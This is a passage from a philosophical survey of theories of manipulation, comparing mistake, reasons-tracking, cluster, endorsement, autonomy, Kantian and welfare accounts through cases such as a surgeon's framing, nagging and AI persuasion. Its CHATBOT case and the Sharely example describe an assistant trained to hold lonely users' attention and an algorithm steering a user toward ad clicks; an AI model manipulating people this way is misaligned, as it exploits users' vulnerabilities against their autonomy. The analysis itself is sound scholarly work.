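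One reply is that the first parent manipulated the situation, not the other parent's mind. In his 1996 article, Noggle set aside cases in which someone changes a person's circumstances, comparing them to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. But the two are hard to separate here. The teenager also changes the parent's circumstances, by making refusal more unpleasant, and nagging is one of the cases the Mistake Account was meant to explain.

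Cohen's next example involves no bad choice. A friend can't make up her mind, although everyone can see that she will end up choosing option X and that X is best for her by her own standards. Someone who cares about her fears that X will soon be unavailable, so he rushes and irritates her until she shouts that she'll take it. He has used pressure to bypass her reasoning, but she has chosen what she judged best. Noggle could answer that making the right choice in the wrong way is also a mistake. But that would stretch "mistake" well beyond weakness of will, and Cohen doubts that giving in to others is always a failing. He thinks people who live together need some willingness to be swayed.

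The disagreement continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for the journal's September 2026 issue, with comments from four other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

### Failing to track reasons

Other attempts at a single definition focus on the connection between the influence and the person's reasons. Gorin thinks that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In the full definition, which Cohen quotes, A manipulates B if A deliberately and non-coercively influences B to do something and one of these conditions holds:

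1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but A isn't motivated by that reason.
3. B's reason does motivate A, but A deliberately gets B to act for a different one.
4. A uses a means that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as framing or background music.

The second condition is the most distinctive, because it implies that someone can manipulate with good arguments. Gorin supports it with a story about a man who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before telling the lie. If you found his diary a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along, although everything he told you was true and useful. The politician in ELECTION, who uses sound arguments only because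 they win votes, meets the same condition.

Cohen reads the third condition as covering people who are committed to giving good reasons but also have ulterior motives, and he thinks it can count innocent people as manipulators. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. David truthfully tells her that she would make useful contacts there, but he is really hoping she will bring a friend he is attracted to. Cohen sees no manipulation here, since she asked a question and got a good answer. But he thinks David does manipulate Dina if he approaches her, knowing she is interested in him, and tells her the same thing for the same motive. Gorin's definition doesn't mention who started the conversation or what David knows about Dina's feelings, so we have to rely on a prior sense of what manipulation is to see that these details matter. The fourth condition has the familiar problem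 that some influences, such as a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder, are neither arguments nor manipulation.

Massimo Renzo's account, published in 2025, is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo adds that this is a way of using her as a means. David doesn't interfere with Dina's reasoning in either version of the party story, so on this account he probably doesn't manipulate her. The same seems true of the politician in ELECTION. Renzo's account therefore doesn't count the honest answer that troubled Cohen as manipulation, but it may also exclude some people whom Gorin and Cohen would call manipulators.

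Both philosophers also need to say which reasons they mean. In one of Gorin's cases, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God life would be meaningless and not worth continuing. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments for atheism and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Jacques responded perfectly to his reasons as judged by his own beliefs and values, but judged by the reasons he really had, he probably made a terrible mistake, and James took advantage of it. So if manipulation means interfering with someone's response to reasons, whether James manipulated Jacques could depend on which standard we use. Gorin's second condition avoids the problem, because James didn't care whether Jacques had good reason to die, but it does so by looking at James's motive.

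An objective standard leads to the more natural verdict on James, but it requires somebody to decide what other people have reason to do, which is why Tarsney rejected it. Sarah Skwire made a related complaint about a book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. She thought they inferred manipulation from choices they considered irrational, and that this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

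### A concept without a boundary

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have given up looking for a definition. In 1995 Felicia Ackerman connected manipulation with a list of features, including deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is either necessary or sufficient. Cohen's 2025 book develops the idea further. He thinks that manipulation is a cluster concept, which means that we identify it by its resemblance to clear examples. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor, that of operating a person like a machine. The metaphor fits better the more of these features an influence has, and the more strongly it has them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains:

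- The influencer intends to work the person like a mechanism.
- The influence operates by getting into her head.
- It exploits her psychological vulnerabilities.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects she doesn't want.
- It differs from what people would expect in the situation.

NAGGING scores highly for exploiting a weakness and for unwanted effects, but not for secrecy. SURGERY scores highly for secrecy, but not for the other two. The patient doesn't see how the wording affects her, but she may welcome the result, and surgeons routinely quote survival rates. Both can be moderately good examples of manipulation despite having little in common, which Rudinow's definition left unexplained.

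Cohen supports this view mainly by pointing to the failure of the alternatives. That is good evidence but not conclusive, since someone may yet find a better definition. His stronger point is that we need some grasp of manipulation before we can apply the definitions we have, as the two versions of the party story show.

The cluster view is a problem for anyone who needs a rule. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether an app may send a fifth reminder. Two inspectors could agree that the reminder is not hidden, exploits tiredness and has an unwanted effect, and still disagree about whether it is manipulative enough to ban. They can't use the cluster view to settle this, because on that view there is no boundary to find.

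The inspectors could draw a line themselves. No precise speed separates driving safely from driving too fast, but a speed limit is still useful. Sunstein takes this approach in proposing a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, for which he argues an approximate definition is enough. Barnhill suggests that in many practical disputes we should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. The inspectors could then ask whether apps should be allowed to wear people down, without deciding whether doing so is manipulation. This is probably the better course for a regulator, although it gives up the hope of using a theory of manipulation to decide which features to ban.

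### The surgeon and the endorsement test

All these accounts differ from Tarsney's test, but not all in the same way. Suppose that the patient in SURGERY would refuse the operation if the surgeon said nothing, and that she accepts it after they talk. The conversation could go in four ways:

- **Framing, endorsed.** The surgeon gives only the 90% survival figure, which tips her into accepting. On informed reflection she would endorse accepting.
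- **Framing, not endorsed.** The surgeon does the same, but she would endorse refusing.
- **Honest error.** The surgeon gives both figures and explains them fairly, without knowing that newer public data are much worse. She would endorse refusing if she had seen those data.
- **Sound advice for a fee.** The surgeon gives both figures, which are correct, and explains them fairly. She would endorse accepting, but the surgeon cares only about the fee.

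The table shows whether each account implies that the surgeon manipulated her.

| Account | Framing, endorsed | Framing, not endorsed | Honest error | Sound advice for a fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement test | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless a hidden motive is enough |
| Non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trickery and the Mistake Account | Only if the surgeon is trying to distort her view of the risk | Only if the surgeon is trying to distort her view of the risk | No | No |
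| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Gorin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Renzo | Only if the surgeon means her to respond badly to her reasons | Only if the surgeon means her to respond badly to her reasons | No | No |
| Cohen's cluster | To some degree | To a greater degree | Hardly at all | Perhaps slightly |

When framing leads the patient to a choice she would endorse, the endorsement test gives no ground for objecting. On the hidden and non-rational accounts, the faulty means is enough to make the framing manipulative. Noggle's position is in between. Like Tarsney, he looks at where the influence leads, but he considers the patient's state of mind instead of her choice. On his account, if she was more frightened than the odds justified and the survival figure calmed her, the surgeon improved her deliberation and didn't manipulate her. If the surgeon was trying to make her underestimate the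 risk, he manipulated her, even if she chose the operation she would have endorsed.

Cohen objects that a process can be manipulative even when its results are good. For example, it can be reasonable for someone to feel guilty but still manipulative to rub it in. Gorin's case of the depressed patient is similar. He says the doctor's framing substitutes for the reasoning her depression has impaired, but he still calls it manipulation.

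The accounts also disagree about when a sound means of influence can manipulate. Under Tarsney's test, it can if the information is wrong and leads the patient to a choice she wouldn't endorse. For Gorin, it can if the surgeon has the wrong motive, even when the patient makes a choice she would endorse. Neither result fits the ordinary meaning of "manipulation" very well, because the surgeon with outdated figures has made a mistake, and the patient of the surgeon who wants the fee has received exactly the advice she needed. But Tarsney's test at least identifies a patient who is worse off by her own standards, while Gorin's condition identifies a surgeon she might be wise not to trust next time.

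Definitions based on the means of influence also work when the patient has no settled view to endorse. If her considered judgment depends on which of two reports she reads first, Tarsney's test can't determine whether she was manipulated. The hidden and non-rational accounts can, because they don't depend on what she would endorse. The drawback is that they treat the 10% death rate the same way as the 90% survival rate, so under these accounts a surgeon who deliberately chooses either figure for its effect is manipulating her. The surgeon can largely avoid this by giving her both figures, although their order may still influence her.

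## Autonomy accounts and the right choice reached by the wrong means

Suppose a surgeon quotes only the 90% survival rate to get a patient to agree to an operation that she would have endorsed anyway. Several definitions based on the means of influence count this as manipulation, but they don't explain why the patient should mind. On an autonomy account, she should mind because the decision was hers and the surgeon made part of it for her.

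### What makes a motive someone's own

An autonomous person governs herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), theories of autonomy usually require competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, which means that a person's motives are in some sense her own. Most adults meet the competence requirement. Philosophers disagree much more about what makes a motive a person's own.

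Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. For Frankfurt, she acts freely only if she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. He was writing about free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, but other philosophers adopted his idea as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin's early account similarly required a person to identify with her motives.

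One problem is that a brainwasher could give someone both a desire and her approval of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Dworkin's early work dealt with this by adding that a person isn't autonomous if she identifies with a motive only because others have decisively influenced her in certain ways. Another problem is that people don't approve of everything that is truly theirs. A man may wish he were less stubborn, but his stubborn decisions are still his own. Partly in response to this kind of objection, Dworkin later dropped the requirement that a person identify with her desires and required only that she be able to ask whether she does.

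According to John Christman's 1991 account, a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she wouldn't reject it after reflecting, in a minimally rational way, on how she acquired it. A medical student who learns that her parents deliberately praised medicine at dinner throughout her childhood might not mind. If she learns that they also hid an acceptance letter from a music school, she may come to see her ambition as theirs.

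Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that autonomy also requires independence from the will of other people. A storm that turns a hiker back doesn't reduce her independence, but a guide who turns her back by lying about a storm does, even if she ends up in the same place.

These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same person. In CHATBOT, the lonely user wants to keep talking and is glad to want it, so on Frankfurt's account nothing is wrong. On Christman's account, it matters whether the user would reject that wish after learning that the company trained the assistant to hold people's attention. On Raz's account, it matters whether training the assistant this way subjects its users to the company's will.

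Appeals to independence can also become circular. The encyclopedia describes autonomy as living by motives that are not "the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". If autonomy means freedom from manipulation, nobody can use it to explain what manipulation is. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, say that many researchers assume this equivalence when they argue that online technology manipulates people and therefore undermines their autonomy. They hold that a person can be manipulated while fully autonomous.

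### Sarah Buss's objections

Philosophers more often appeal to autonomy to explain why manipulation is wrong than to define it. Their argument has three premises:

1. A competent adult has authority over her own beliefs and choices.
2. Manipulation interferes with her use of that authority.
3. It is pro tanto wrong to interfere with it without her consent.

If these premises are true, manipulation is pro tanto wrong even when it benefits the person manipulated. The argument also explains why manipulation seems to invalidate consent. A patient's agreement to surgery matters because it expresses her authority over her own body. If the surgeon manipulates her into agreeing, her agreement may express the surgeon's plans instead.

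Sarah Buss rejected this line of argument in 2005. She denies that manipulation takes away a person's choice, since a manipulator usually relies on the victim to choose. Iago feeds Othello's jealousy, but Othello decides to kill Desdemona. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), which Buss co-wrote, describes Othello as the author of his actions even though he fails to do what he has good reason to do. On its account of weakness of will, people who act against their better judgment also authorize what they do, so the parent who gives in to nagging would still be autonomous.

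Defenders of the argument can reply that autonomy includes being able to achieve the ends one has chosen. Othello wants to act on good reasons, and Iago has made sure that he won't. In a sense, Othello also never authorized what he did, because he meant to punish an unfaithful wife and the wife he killed was faithful.

*Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance* rejects this kind of reply, arguing that neither false beliefs nor ignorance compromises autonomy, but that valid consent requires more information than autonomy does. On this view, a misled patient could choose autonomously and still not give valid consent, so manipulation could matter a great deal in medicine without threatening autonomy.

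Another weakness of the reply is that people can fail to achieve their ends without being manipulated. If Othello had come across Desdemona's handkerchief by chance and drawn the same conclusion, he would have been just as far from achieving his ends, so that failure can't be what is special about being manipulated. Raz's requirement does separate the two cases, because another person directs what Othello does only in Shakespeare's version.

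Buss's other objection is that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation. She says manipulation and deception are "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which often involves, and may even require, behaviour that we could fairly call manipulative. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, agree with her that seduction, and hence deception, is sometimes morally fine, but they still think autonomy helps explain why deception is wrong when it is. Patricia Greenspan suggests that autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships than to other dealings between people, though it still sets important limits on those relationships.

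One answer to Buss is that manipulation isn't wrong if an autonomous person would consent to it. The argument can still conclude that manipulation is wrong in cases where the person wouldn't consent, but its basis has changed. Whether a lover's tactics are wrong now depends mainly on whether the other person would agree to them, and saying that they interfere with autonomy adds little.

### Reasons as levers

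Kantian philosophers think manipulation is wrong because of how the manipulator treats the other person. For Kant, people's capacity to govern themselves by reason entitles them to respect, and we must never use anyone merely as a means. Thomas Hill took this to imply that we should try to reason with people instead of using non-rational techniques on them. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) makes a broad Kantian case that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion all deprive people of agency, insult their dignity and fail to respect their autonomy.

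Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ...", so a bad reason is as good as a sound one if it works. The politician in ELECTION fits this description, since he would switch to worse arguments if they won more votes. Mills might not call him a manipulator, because her definition requires bad reasons disguised as good ones. But her description explains why a voter who discovered his attitude could feel insulted, even though the voter's reasoning was sound and nobody had interfered with it.

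Massimo Renzo's version of the Kantian argument offers an answer to Buss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a manipulator takes over a person's practical agency, her capacity to act on reasons, and turns it against itself. Iago's plan depends on Othello's deliberation. Othello still makes a choice, but on Renzo's view that is part of what Iago exploits. This view is more convincing than the claim that manipulation deprives people of agency, which seems false of most victims.

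Kantian accounts risk condemning every appeal to feeling, a familiar problem for definitions based on non-rational influence. Renzo avoids this by objecting only to influence meant to make people respond badly to their reasons.

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation itself never makes an act wrong, and that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. A swindler, for instance, wrongs his victim by taking her property. To defend this view, Gibert has to identify such a right in every case of wrongful manipulation, and there must be independent reason to think the right exists. This is easy in the swindler's case but harder when a friend plays on someone's guilt for that person's own good.

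The table applies Frankfurt's, Christman's, Raz's and Mills's ideas to the six cases. In each column, "yes" counts against the influence.

| Case | Frankfurt: would the person disown the motive? | Christman: would the person reject it on learning where it came from? | Raz: did someone impose their will? | Mills: did someone treat reasons as levers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURGERY | Unlikely, as she wants to get well | Perhaps, if the wording decided it | Yes, if the surgeon chose the wording to steer her | Probably |
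| NAGGING | Probably | Probably, though the parent knew all along | To some degree | No, as the teenager relies on tiredness |
| LEAVING | Perhaps | Depends on Tonya | Yes | Yes, if Irving doesn't care whether her guilt is warranted |
| ELECTION | No | Unlikely, as the arguments are sound | Doubtful | Yes |
| SELECTION | No | Perhaps, if the missing facts matter to Bob | To some degree | Doubtful, as Anna believes her case |
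| CHATBOT | Not if the user welcomes the company | Perhaps | Only if training an assistant can do this | Unclear, as nobody chose the methods |

### LEAVING and its opposite

In LEAVING, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back. Suppose Irving stops her by making her feel guilty about the trouble her friends have taken. She would have gone back without the guilt trip, but under semi-ideal conditions she would endorse staying away. Because Irving led her towards the choice she would endorse, his guilt trip does not count as manipulation under the endorsement test.

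Most autonomy accounts give some reason to object to what Irving did. On Raz's account, he decided what would move Tonya, when she should have decided that herself. The same objection applies on Christman's account if she would reject her guilt on learning how Irving produced it. Frankfurt's account is less clear, because Tonya wants to act on her wish to leave, but guilt is what moved her, and she may not want guilt to control her decisions.

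Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy could say that Irving supports Tonya's autonomy and so does nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation prefers a different reply. Irving briefly undermines her autonomy, so it would have been better to help her another way, but he increases it overall, so he may be justified. A teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that later opens up new careers might have the same defence.

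This reply treats autonomy as something a person can give up now to get more of later. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks that Tonya's autonomy limits what others may do to her, however much they increase it in the end. Renzo, for example, objects that even if Irving wants only to help Tonya reach her own goal, he isn't treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

The defence also assumes that Tonya's earlier decision represents her own will. But people can abandon their earlier plans and still govern themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy points out. If Tonya has thought again and changed her mind, going back could be as autonomous as leaving was, and Irving would be overriding her. The endorsement test handles this more neatly, because it relies on what she would endorse when informed, not on what she decided last month or feels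 tonight. However, it gives her sincere objection tonight no weight in itself.

The accounts also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose Omar is wondering whether to leave a steady job and train as a pilot. His friend Grace thinks he should and tells him so. She gives her reasons, mentions the drawbacks she knows about, answers his questions and urges him to sleep on it. Omar finds her arguments convincing and resigns. If he had read everything publicly available and thought about it for a month, he would have found a good reply to her main argument and endorsed staying.

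The endorsement test implies that Grace manipulated Omar, although she may have said nothing false. On any of the autonomy accounts, she did what one person ought to do when advising another. Tarsney stresses the potential scale of AI persuasion, which is a good reason to measure what an AI's arguments lead people to believe or do, but it doesn't make Grace a manipulator.

### Would the person accept the influence?

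One possible repair is to test for process endorsement, which is the person's acceptance of how she was influenced rather than of the choice it led to. An evaluator would ask whether she would accept the influence if she understood how it worked and had time to think about it. Omar probably would accept Grace's influence. Tonya might be grateful for Irving's guilt trip or might tell him that he should have talked to her honestly, and the result of the test would depend on her reaction.

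This approach has some advantages over other ways of judging the means. It doesn't require the influence to be hidden, so it can explain what is wrong with nagging, which the parent understands and still resents. It also avoids Tarsney's objection that a trustworthy system might bypass people's deliberation, because a driver who follows a navigation app without thinking may be happy, on reflection, to be guided that way.

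A person can accept an influence that works only if it is hidden from her. Suppose a doctor gives a patient with chronic pain an inert pill and truthfully says that it helps many people with her condition. The pill will help her only if she doesn't know it is a placebo. She might still accept this influence, and could even have asked for it in advance: "If you ever think a placebo would help, give me one and don't tell me."

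But her answer may depend on how the evaluator describes the influence. She might accept this pill on this occasion but reject a practice in which her doctor decides when to mislead her, because she could then never be sure what a prescription contained. Both descriptions are accurate, so the evaluator has to choose between them, and that choice can determine whether the doctor's act counts as manipulation.

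Courtship raises the question of when to ask for a person's endorsement. Most people know that someone on a first date dresses carefully and hides some nervousness, and they would hardly object if someone explained why this works. *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* discusses a very different case, taken from a book about "pickup artists". One of them, Ross Jeffries, asks an initially uninterested waitress questions that bring back feelings of attraction. He links those feelings to particular gestures, touches and objects through a hypnotic technique, then uses these to trigger the feelings again.

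Unlike a blanket objection to non-rational influence, process endorsement can distinguish these cases. The waitress would probably have refused if Jeffries had explained his plan beforehand. But if the technique worked well enough, she might say afterwards that she didn't mind, and her acceptance would itself be a product of the influence. The same problem arises when later values are used as the baseline. The evaluator should therefore ask what she would have accepted before he started. This protects her from Jeffries, but it also lets a person's refusal decide the matter even when they are too suspicious to accept any courtship.

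Disclosing a nudge may achieve little. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) discusses an employer that enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Suppose it enrols 100 people and explains on the form that it chose this default because people tend to stick with defaults. Twenty people read the explanation and stay in the plan, ten opt out, and seventy never look at the form. Only the twenty had a real chance to accept the influence and did so. For the seventy, the employer can claim at most that they would accept it if they read the form. Many probably would, because they would rather not spend time comparing pensions.

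Sunstein defends nudges by arguing that every choice has to be presented in some way. If every presentation steers people, nobody can reject them all, and a person can only say which she prefers. Koralus replies that researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that make a significant difference. For many choices, people respond in much the same way to a wide range of equivalent wordings. So an employer who deliberately looks for the one wording that shifts people's choices can't excuse it by saying that any wording would have shifted them.

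There are three ways to add process endorsement to Tarsney's test:

- Influence is manipulative if the person would reject either the choice or the means. This covers Irving's guilt trip if Tonya would object to it, but it still makes Grace a manipulator.
- Influence is manipulative only if the person would reject both. This clears Grace, but it also clears Irving, however strongly Tonya would object to his tactic.
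- Influence is manipulative if the person would reject the means, whatever she thinks of the choice. This gives the more natural result in both cases.

Only the last version, process endorsement, deals with both conflicts, and it does so by dropping the person's endorsement of her choice from the test. This makes the test an autonomy account, very close to Christman's but applied to an influence instead of a desire. It keeps the most practical part of Tarsney's approach, because researchers could show people how a system had influenced them and ask whether they accept that influence. Researchers could still measure separately whether the system leads people away from the choices they would endorse, without calling every such failure manipulation.

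### Social media and AI advice

Recent work on technology has focused more on autonomy, partly because it is hard to show that a company or an algorithm intends to manipulate anyone. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) considers online influence pro tanto wrong if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. For Graff, a person is autonomous only if she can act on considerations that really count in favour of what she does, and those considerations fit her wider commitments and plans.

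In Graff's main example, Alice opens a fictional social media site, Sharely, one evening. It shows her photo after photo of her friends at parties, until she feels dissatisfied with staying at home. Then it shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two, for a band she only vaguely likes. The site's algorithm earns reward for keeping people on the site and getting them to click on advertisements, and it has learned that this sequence works on people like Alice, especially in the evening. Graff thinks Alice's decision may no longer really be her own.

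One concert is weak evidence of that. Alice might endorse an evening out with a friend after any amount of reflection, so the evening would pass the endorsement test, but she might well object to how the site got her there. The worry is more serious if the site arranges what she sees like this every day, since her habits could come to depend more on what gets clicks than on anything she cares about. Because Graff's view concerns risk, a regulator could act on it without proving that Alice in particular had lost any autonomy. But Graff doesn't offer clear-cut criteria for recognizing wrongful influence, so the regulator would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

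*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) builds the idea into its classification of harms, using the term "process harm" for harm that lies in the way a system persuades someone. It claims that deception and a lack of transparency always involve a high level of process harm, because they always circumvent rational decision-making. "Always" seems too strong, since the patient who asks her doctor to give her a placebo someday without telling her has used her rational decision-making to agree to a lack of transparency.

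Koralus worries that as life gets more complicated, people who refuse AI advice may become unable to act effectively, while those who rely on it may find that their priorities come less and less from themselves, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". An assistant that nudges users towards whatever is good for them would make this worse. Koralus proposes that assistants should work more like Socrates, asking questions that help users think a problem through and reach their own judgment.

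Process endorsement could miss the danger Koralus describes if evaluators consider only one influence at a time. A user who follows 20 suggestions a day about what to read, buy and say will have followed 7,300 in a year. She might accept how the assistant arrived at each one and still be dismayed at how little of the year she had planned herself. An evaluator would need to ask her about the whole pattern. Asking questions can also steer people. An assistant that asks someone about the salary in a new job, but never about the effect on her children, has influenced her decision. But she still has to work out the answers, and may think of the children herself as she does.

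## Welfare accounts and harm to the person influenced

A user who follows an assistant's suggestions for a year may plan little of that year herself but end it healthier, richer and happier. On an autonomy account, she could still have a reason to object. On a welfare account, only how well her life goes matters, so the account needs a theory of what makes a life go well.

### Three theories of welfare

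Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit, who divided theories of welfare into three kinds in 1984:

- On hedonist theories, a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains.
- On desire theories, it goes better the more the person gets what she wants. Full-information theories count only what she would want if she knew the facts.
- On objective list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Health, friendship and knowledge are usually on the list.

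In CHATBOT, the lonely user enjoys the assistant's company and wants more of it. A hedonist would say that the conversations are good for the user unless they lead to more loneliness later. On an objective list theory, they could be bad for the user even if the enjoyment lasts, because they take up evenings in which the user might have made friends. On an informed-desire theory, whether they are good for the user depends on what the user would want after learning the facts and thinking them over.

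Tarsney's endorsement test also depends on what an informed person would favour, so it can look like a welfare account. The two agree only if the welfare account is based on informed desires and the person is choosing purely for her own sake.

Suppose a violinist would endorse ten years of gruelling practice even after reading how unhappy many soloists are, and a chatbot talks her into a pleasant office job. A hedonist would say the chatbot helped her because she gets more pleasure, but under the endorsement test it manipulated her. Similarly, suppose a recluse would endorse living alone after any amount of reflection, and a chatbot persuades him to join a choir. On an objective list theory he benefits by gaining friendship, but under the test he too was manipulated. An informed-desire theory fits the test better, since it would count both people as worse off. The fit is still only approximate,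 because Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions provide less information than most such theories require.

People make other choices for someone else's sake. A nurse who discovers that her hospital is covering up deaths may expect to lose her job if she reports it, but still endorse reporting it because the patients matter more. A chatbot that frightens her into silence protects her welfare but leads her away from the choice she would endorse.

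A desire theorist could reply that the nurse wants the patients to be safe, so reporting the hospital satisfies her desires and is good for her. Parfit gave a well-known example that counts against this reply. You meet a stranger who is ill and hope that she recovers. Years later she does, but you never hear of it. Your desire is satisfied, yet it is hard to believe that your life has gone better. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about the person's own life.

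### Self-interest in the definition

Welfare can be used to define manipulation, to explain why it is wrong, or to justify it. The definition "influence that makes the person worse off" is far too broad because it would include a friend's honest but bad investment tip.

Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, uses self-interest more carefully. She starts from Noggle's view that a manipulator moves a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal settings, but thinks it covers too much. In a fictional example, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that "tough" decisions such as invading Iraq will get him re-elected. Invading a country to stay in office is excessively self-interested, so Rove has moved Bush away from the ideal. But Barnhill doesn't think this is manipulation, because Rove has only advised Bush on how to get what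 he wants. She contrasts Rove with a father who makes his daughter feel so guilty about worrying her parents that she cancels a trip to Brazil. The father does manipulate his daughter, by making her feel too much guilt and care too little about her own interests.

Barnhill rejects the view that influence is manipulative only if the person ends up acting against her own interests. Her counterexample is a stubborn patient who refuses to take heart medicine that would greatly reduce his risk of another heart attack. A nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" and he takes it. The medicine is good for him, but the nurse has still manipulated him.

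Barnhill's solution is to look at the kind of influence instead of its result. Someone manipulates a person by making her fall short of the ideals in ways that typically aren't in her self-interest. Making medical decisions to please someone who flirts with you typically isn't in your self-interest, even though it worked out well this time. Barnhill also includes ways of falling short that are likely to be against the person's interests in the present context. This covers a case where Rove secretly works for Bush's opponent and stirs up a rivalry that usually helps Bush but will now put voters off.

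Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, objects that Barnhill's definition leaves out manipulation that benefits people, such as a sales pitch that manipulates you into buying a car you end up loving. He seems to overlook the word "typically" in the definition. If the salesman flattered you into buying the car, he influenced you in a way that typically costs people money, so he still manipulated you under that definition.

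The word "typically" causes a different problem, because whether an influence is typically bad for people depends on how broadly we describe it. Suppose a doctor deliberately makes a smoker more afraid of cancer than the odds justify. Exaggerated fear is typically bad for people, but exaggerated fear of smoking is typically good for them. Both descriptions fit what the doctor did, and the definition doesn't specify which one to use.

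### Harm as the explanation of the wrong

Most manipulators want something for themselves, and their victims often pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions manipulative relationships that lead to subordination and abuse, and advertising that costs people money. On a pure harm account, manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person, and only because it does. The main argument against this has two premises:

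1. If harm to the person were the only thing wrong with manipulation, manipulation that benefits her would not be even pro tanto wrong.
2. Some manipulation that benefits the person is pro tanto wrong.

The nurse's flirting and Irving's guilt trip in LEAVING both support the second premise, since in each case it would have been better to help the person some other way. According to the encyclopedia, pointing out that paternalistic nudges benefit people isn't enough to settle the debate about them, and few people, if any, defend the pure harm account. It is plausible, though, that harm makes manipulation worse.

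A welfarist, who thinks that only welfare ultimately matters, has to explain why the second premise seems true. Part of the explanation is risk. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, because he might have killed someone. Manipulators also risk causing harm, because they are often mistaken about what is good for other people. But the nurse takes hardly any risk, since she knows the medicine works.

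The strongest reply is that a rule against manipulation serves welfare even though it forbids some beneficial acts. Sunstein bases this argument on the view that people usually know their own interests best, which he associates with John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. Someone who wants to help can normally just give the person the facts, so someone who manipulates her instead may well be seeking his own benefit.

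To see how the rule could work, suppose 100 people each believe that a friend needs manipulating for the friend's own good. Thirty are right and would benefit their friends by 10 points each, while seventy are wrong and would harm their friends by 10 points each. If all 100 manipulate their friends, the friends gain 300 points and lose 700. As long as the 100 can't tell which group they belong to, none of them should try. People who grow up with such a rule will also feel uneasy about the thirty who were right, and a welfarist can say that only this unease supports the second premise.

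This explains a lot of our disapproval, but it also implies that our unease is misplaced when the manipulator clearly knows best and means well. Sunstein accepts this, describing the norm against manipulation as a heuristic that can lead to serious errors in such cases. Yet the patient might resent how the nurse handled him even if he agreed that she was right about the medicine. The rule's usefulness in other cases doesn't explain why he would have a complaint in this one.

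A welfarist could answer that the nurse did harm the patient slightly, by treating him without respect. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, allows that dignity might be part of welfare or might be a separate value. If it is part of welfare, every manipulated person loses something, and the pure harm account survives. But the welfarist would then have to explain why manipulation violates a person's dignity, and the most obvious explanations come from autonomy accounts and Kant.

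Welfare is a less controversial justification for manipulation. In one of Sunstein's examples, officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they take a certain step. The warning is true, but the risk would rise only from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative and says it might be justified if it saves a number of lives.

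In a population of ten million, the difference is 200 deaths, or a one in 50,000 chance of avoiding death for any one person. If the officials are asking for an hour of exercise a day, someone who hates exercise could reasonably decide it isn't worth it. The campaign might therefore do a lot of good in total while leading many people to make a choice that is bad for them.

### "As judged by themselves"

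In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The phrase is meant to stop planners from imposing their own idea of a good life. In their view, people choose badly when they make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental abilities and complete self-control. These conditions are more demanding than Tarsney's semi-ideal ones.

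The economist Robert Sugden objects that people often have no considered preference that a planner could discover. In 2016 he and two colleagues argued that behavioural economists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would emerge if we removed the person's mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria where the manager decides which foods diners see first. Suppose a diner takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit does. She feels more like eating whichever comes first, and that isn't an error of fact or logic. Perfect reasoning therefore wouldn't reveal which one she really wants.

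If such diners are happy with their dessert either way, both arrangements make them better off as judged by themselves. The standard then gives the manager no reason to put the fruit first.

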